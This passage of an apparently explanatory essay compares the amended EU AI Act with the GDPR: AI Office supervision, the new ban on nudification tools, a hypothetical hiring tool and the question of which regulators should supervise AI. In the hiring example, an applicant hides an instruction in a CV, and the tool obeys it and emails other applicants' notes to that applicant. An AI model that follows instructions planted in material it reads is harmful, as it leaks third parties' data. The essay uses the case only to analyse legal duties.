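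The amendments also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of many finished AI products. It supervises an AI system if the same company, or another in its group, made the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and finance. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms. ChatGPT appears to meet the first condition, and Grok appears to meet both. The AI Office can inspect offices, order access to systems and make a company's promises legally binding. It must publish these commitments with the company's name, whereas the DPC did not name the companies that promised not to train on private messages.

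Changes to the GDPR are moving more slowly. They are in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus that would loosen the rules on breach reports and confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. In July 2026 the law firm DLA Piper reported that this proposal was still in the legislative process. Fazlioglu, who last updated her comparison of the two laws on 28 October, still expected further changes from the two reform packages. Until the Parliament and the Council agree, the existing GDPR applies.

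### The ban on undressing tools

After the Grok scandal, the EU added a new ban to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices. It covers AI that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how nudification apps reach people through their services.

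A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to make such images. It also breaks the ban if two conditions are both met:

1. The system's design makes such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification.
2. The provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent them and correct reported misuse.

The preamble gives examples of safeguards, including training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs, restricting its use and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. This regulates a model's output more directly than any GDPR provision does. The reasoning is similar to that of Canada's Privacy Commissioner, who had to interpret a rule about appropriate purposes broadly to reach a similar result. Neither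 he nor the EU says how low the failure rate must be.

The ban also applies to developers who publish an image model for people to run at home. Data protection law probably would not cover them, because they never receive anyone's photograph. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the Act's exemption for much open-source software does not extend to Article 5. Under the preamble, what corrections are reasonable depends partly on how a company releases its system, since a developer cannot repair copies on other people's computers.

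In other respects, the ban is narrower than the GDPR. For images of adults, it does not cover partial nudity where intimate parts remain covered. Many of the Grok images that researchers counted showed people in minimal clothing, so the ban might permit some of them. The GDPR has no such threshold, because any picture of a recognisable person is personal data. The ban also does not apply to the scandal itself, which ended almost eleven months before the ban took effect. The DPC's inquiry into X can cover both the milder images and the earlier period.

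The Act does not apply to individuals using AI for purely personal, non-professional activity, so Stanciuc's claim that it covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose is too broad. Someone who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph and keeps the result private would probably fall outside both the Act and the GDPR, though criminal law may apply.

The amendments partly address the problem of testing safeguards against child abuse images. The preamble allows for testing where national law provides a defence for it. Testers in a country without such a defence still risk committing a crime.

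### A hiring tool under both laws

Suppose a retailer uses a vendor's software to rank job applicants, and the software runs on another company's language model. Of 1,000 applicants, 600 are men and 400 are women, and a recruiter invites the 80 whom the tool ranks highest. These figures are invented, and the tool has two faults:

- One applicant hides an instruction in a CV. The tool follows it and includes notes on other applicants in an automatic email to that person.
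- The tool marks people down for gaps in employment, which are more common among women who have taken time off to care for children. It selects 60 men and 20 women.

The men's success rate is 10% and the women's is 5%. If sex made no difference, about 32 of the 80 would be women, and chance alone would produce 20 or fewer well under 1% of the time. The gap could still have an innocent explanation, such as differences in qualifications, but the retailer would need to look for one.

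The Act lists hiring software as a high-risk use. According to European Outdoor Group's *Council final green light on AI Omnibus*, the rules for uses such as employment now start on 2 December 2027. The table compares what each law would require.

| Question | GDPR, now | AI Act, from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the tool before use? | The retailer, in an impact assessment if the risk is high | The vendor, which tests the tool and certifies it itself |
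| What must applicants know? | How the retailer uses their data | That the retailer uses a high-risk system to help choose staff |
| Who reports the leak? | The retailer, normally within 72 hours of becoming aware of it | The vendor, within 15 days, if the leak is a serious incident |
| What covers the bad ranking? | Fairness, accuracy and the safeguards for automated decisions | The vendor's duties on training data and accuracy, and the retailer's duty to monitor |
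| Can applicants claim compensation? | Yes, from the retailer or the vendor | Not under the Act itself |

The GDPR makes the retailer mainly responsible because it chose the tool. The AI Act puts more of the burden on the vendor, which can repair the tool. This would help a company in Foodinho's position. Article 25(4) of the Act also requires the company that supplies the language model to agree in writing with the vendor on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The GDPR may place no duty on a model maker that never receives the applicants' data.

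The leak could require two reports, but under different conditions. Under the GDPR, the retailer has to report a breach that may put people at risk even if nobody broke the law. Under the AI Act, a leak that injures nobody has to be reported as a serious incident only if it infringes rules that protect fundamental rights. Since a successful attack does not by itself prove an infringement, the vendor could argue that its security was appropriate and that it had nothing to report.

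Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so the retailer might argue that it doesn't apply to the ranking because a recruiter made the decision. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), also decided in December 2023, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A recruiter who simply invites the top 80 is in much the same position as that lender.

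The retailer probably has the data to compare the tool's results for men and women. To find out whether the tool also disadvantages disabled people or ethnic minorities, someone needs to know which applicants belong to those groups, and the GDPR generally prohibits using such data without a specific exception. Article 4a, which the July amendments added to the AI Act, creates an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The company must show that artificial or anonymous data would not be adequate, limit and record access to the data, and delete it afterwards. The exception covers deployers as well as providers, but it does not require either to look for bias.

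Some problems fall under the AI Act but not the GDPR. Suppose the vendor of a hiring tool tests it on invented CVs before selling it and finds that it ranks women lower. The test used no real person's data, so the GDPR does not apply to it, but the AI Act would require the vendor to deal with the problem before putting the tool on the market. Other systems handle no personal data even in use. If an AI system that manages a water supply fails and cuts off a town, the AI Act may require a report within two days, while a data protection authority has no role.

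In other situations, only the GDPR helps. The retailer might keep rejected applicants' CVs for ten years, or the vendor might train its next product on them without a legal basis. If the retailer replaced the tool with a fixed formula written by its staff, the formula would probably not count as an AI system under the Act, but the GDPR would still apply, as it did to Foodinho's rider score. Companion chatbots are not on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 15 would not have required the makers of Replika or Character.AI to test the chatbots' replies. The Act does prohibit AI that exploits a person's age or disability, but only if it is likely to cause significant harm.

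The right-hand column of the table may not apply to the retailer's tool even after December 2027. The high-risk rules cover a system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor that starts selling in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same tool without complying. The rules are stricter for public authorities, whose existing systems must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying language model with a newer one would count as a significant change. If it would, the exemption may not last long, because vendors have good reason to upgrade.

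### Where data protection authorities fit

Data protection authorities have two routes into the Act. The first is to become market surveillance authorities. Article 74(8) requires each country to give that role to its data protection authority, or to another body that meets the same conditions of independence, for certain sensitive uses of AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, these are:

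- biometric systems used in law enforcement, border management, justice or democratic processes;
- other high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration and asylum, the courts and elections.

An authority with this role gets full access to a provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. It can also see the source code if it needs to and other checks have proved insufficient. Hiring tools are not on the list, so each country decides who supervises them.

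The second route is Article 77, which covers bodies that enforce EU law protecting fundamental rights. Since July 2026 such a body has to request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the company if necessary. If the documents are not enough, the body can ask that authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system. The DPC could therefore seek an independent test of the hiring tool without running one itself. It can also still question the company directly under the GDPR.

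It is less clear how this works when the AI Office is the supervisor. The AI Office has the responsibilities of a market surveillance authority, which would include sharing documents under Article 77. But Article 75a(8) limits its use of the information it collects to the purposes of the AI Act. If the AI Office tested Grok's filters, the DPC might not be able to use the results in its own inquiry.

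The European Data Protection Board wanted a larger role for its members. It made its case in Statement 3/2024, adopted in July 2024. According to Mondaq's *European regulators chime in on the interplay between data protection and AI*, the Board asked governments to:

- make data protection authorities the market surveillance authorities for the sensitive uses in Article 74(8);
- consider doing the same for the other high-risk uses on the Act's list, especially those likely to affect people's rights over their data;
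- make them the single point of contact for the public;
- set up clear procedures for cooperation between the different authorities and with the AI Office.

Governments have responded differently:

- Ireland gave its authority some functions under the Act. The Data Protection Commission says these rest on a 2025 regulation and a 2026 statute, and that further legislation will provide for supervision and enforcement powers.
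- Italy's Garante has brought more cases against chatbots than any other European authority, but an Italian law of September 2025 gave market surveillance to the national cybersecurity agency, ACN. The Garante kept its existing powers.
- The German government proposed giving the main role to the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms and energy networks.
- In the Netherlands, the data protection authority and the regulator for digital infrastructure advised the government in 2024 that the data protection authority should supervise most of the listed high-risk uses.

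Job applicants in Ireland and Italy could therefore have to take the same complaint about a hiring tool's accuracy to very different kinds of regulator.

Companies would also benefit from joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EDPB response on the role of data protection authorities* reports that the Board told the AI Office in November 2024 that it was working on guidelines. No joint guidelines from the Board and the Commission appear to be public. They would help with the hiring tool, where somebody has to decide whether a GDPR breach is also a serious incident and how long the retailer may keep logs containing applicants' details.

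### Who should supervise AI

The Board argues that its members already have the necessary experience with data security and with AI in many sectors, and that they are independent of government. The CNIL, the French authority, adds in its publication *AI Act* that giving these authorities the role would improve coordination and help the two laws work together. A single authority could examine the retailer's leak and its biased ranking in one investigation, with one set of documents.

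The authorities' record gives the Board some support. The Garante found the flaw in Foodinho's expert evidence by reading a database query, and the CNIL has published detailed instructions for attacking models to see what they have memorised. The argument about independence is strongest for the police and border systems in Article 74(8), because the government that appoints the supervisor also uses the systems.

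Critics such as the legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz think privacy regulators give too little weight to anything but privacy. People blame a data protection authority when data leak, but hardly anyone notices when it delays a useful product. Safety and privacy can also conflict. A regulator that instinctively prefers less data might discourage the bias tests that would reveal the retailer's problem, or the logs that would show how the leak happened.

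The Board's supporters can reply that data protection is not an absolute right under the GDPR. Recital 4 requires authorities to balance it against other rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. A data protection authority acting under the AI Act would also have to apply that law, whose aims include health, safety and innovation. This only partly answers the objection, which concerns how regulators use the wide discretion that words such as "appropriate" give them.

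A more practical objection is that the authorities may lack the capacity to test AI systems. In the chatbot cases, they mostly examined notices, legal grounds and age checks, and did not test the companies' descriptions of their filters. An authority could learn to test hiring tools or medical software, but it would have to recruit people who know how. Regulators of medical devices or banks already know which errors are dangerous in their fields.

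The drawback of leaving the work to specialists is that a company could have to answer to several authorities about one product, as well as to its data protection authority. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* estimates that more than 2,200 bodies will have powers under the Act, including 208 that protect fundamental rights. If two authorities fine a company for the same conduct, Article 99 requires the one enforcing the Act to take the other's fine into account.

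Giving one authority both roles could also make companies less candid. The AI Act relies on providers to document their systems' known weaknesses. If the authority that receives this documentation can also impose GDPR fines, which reach 4% of turnover for some infringements, providers have a reason to describe those weaknesses vaguely. Separating the authorities reduces this incentive only a little, because Article 77 of the AI Act lets a data protection authority request the same documentation.

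The best supervisor probably depends on the system. Data protection authorities are well placed to supervise AI that the state uses to identify or judge people. Either they or a labour inspectorate that works closely with them could reasonably supervise hiring tools. The most capable general-purpose models need a supervisor that can examine dangers unrelated to personal data, and the Act has already given that role to the AI Office.
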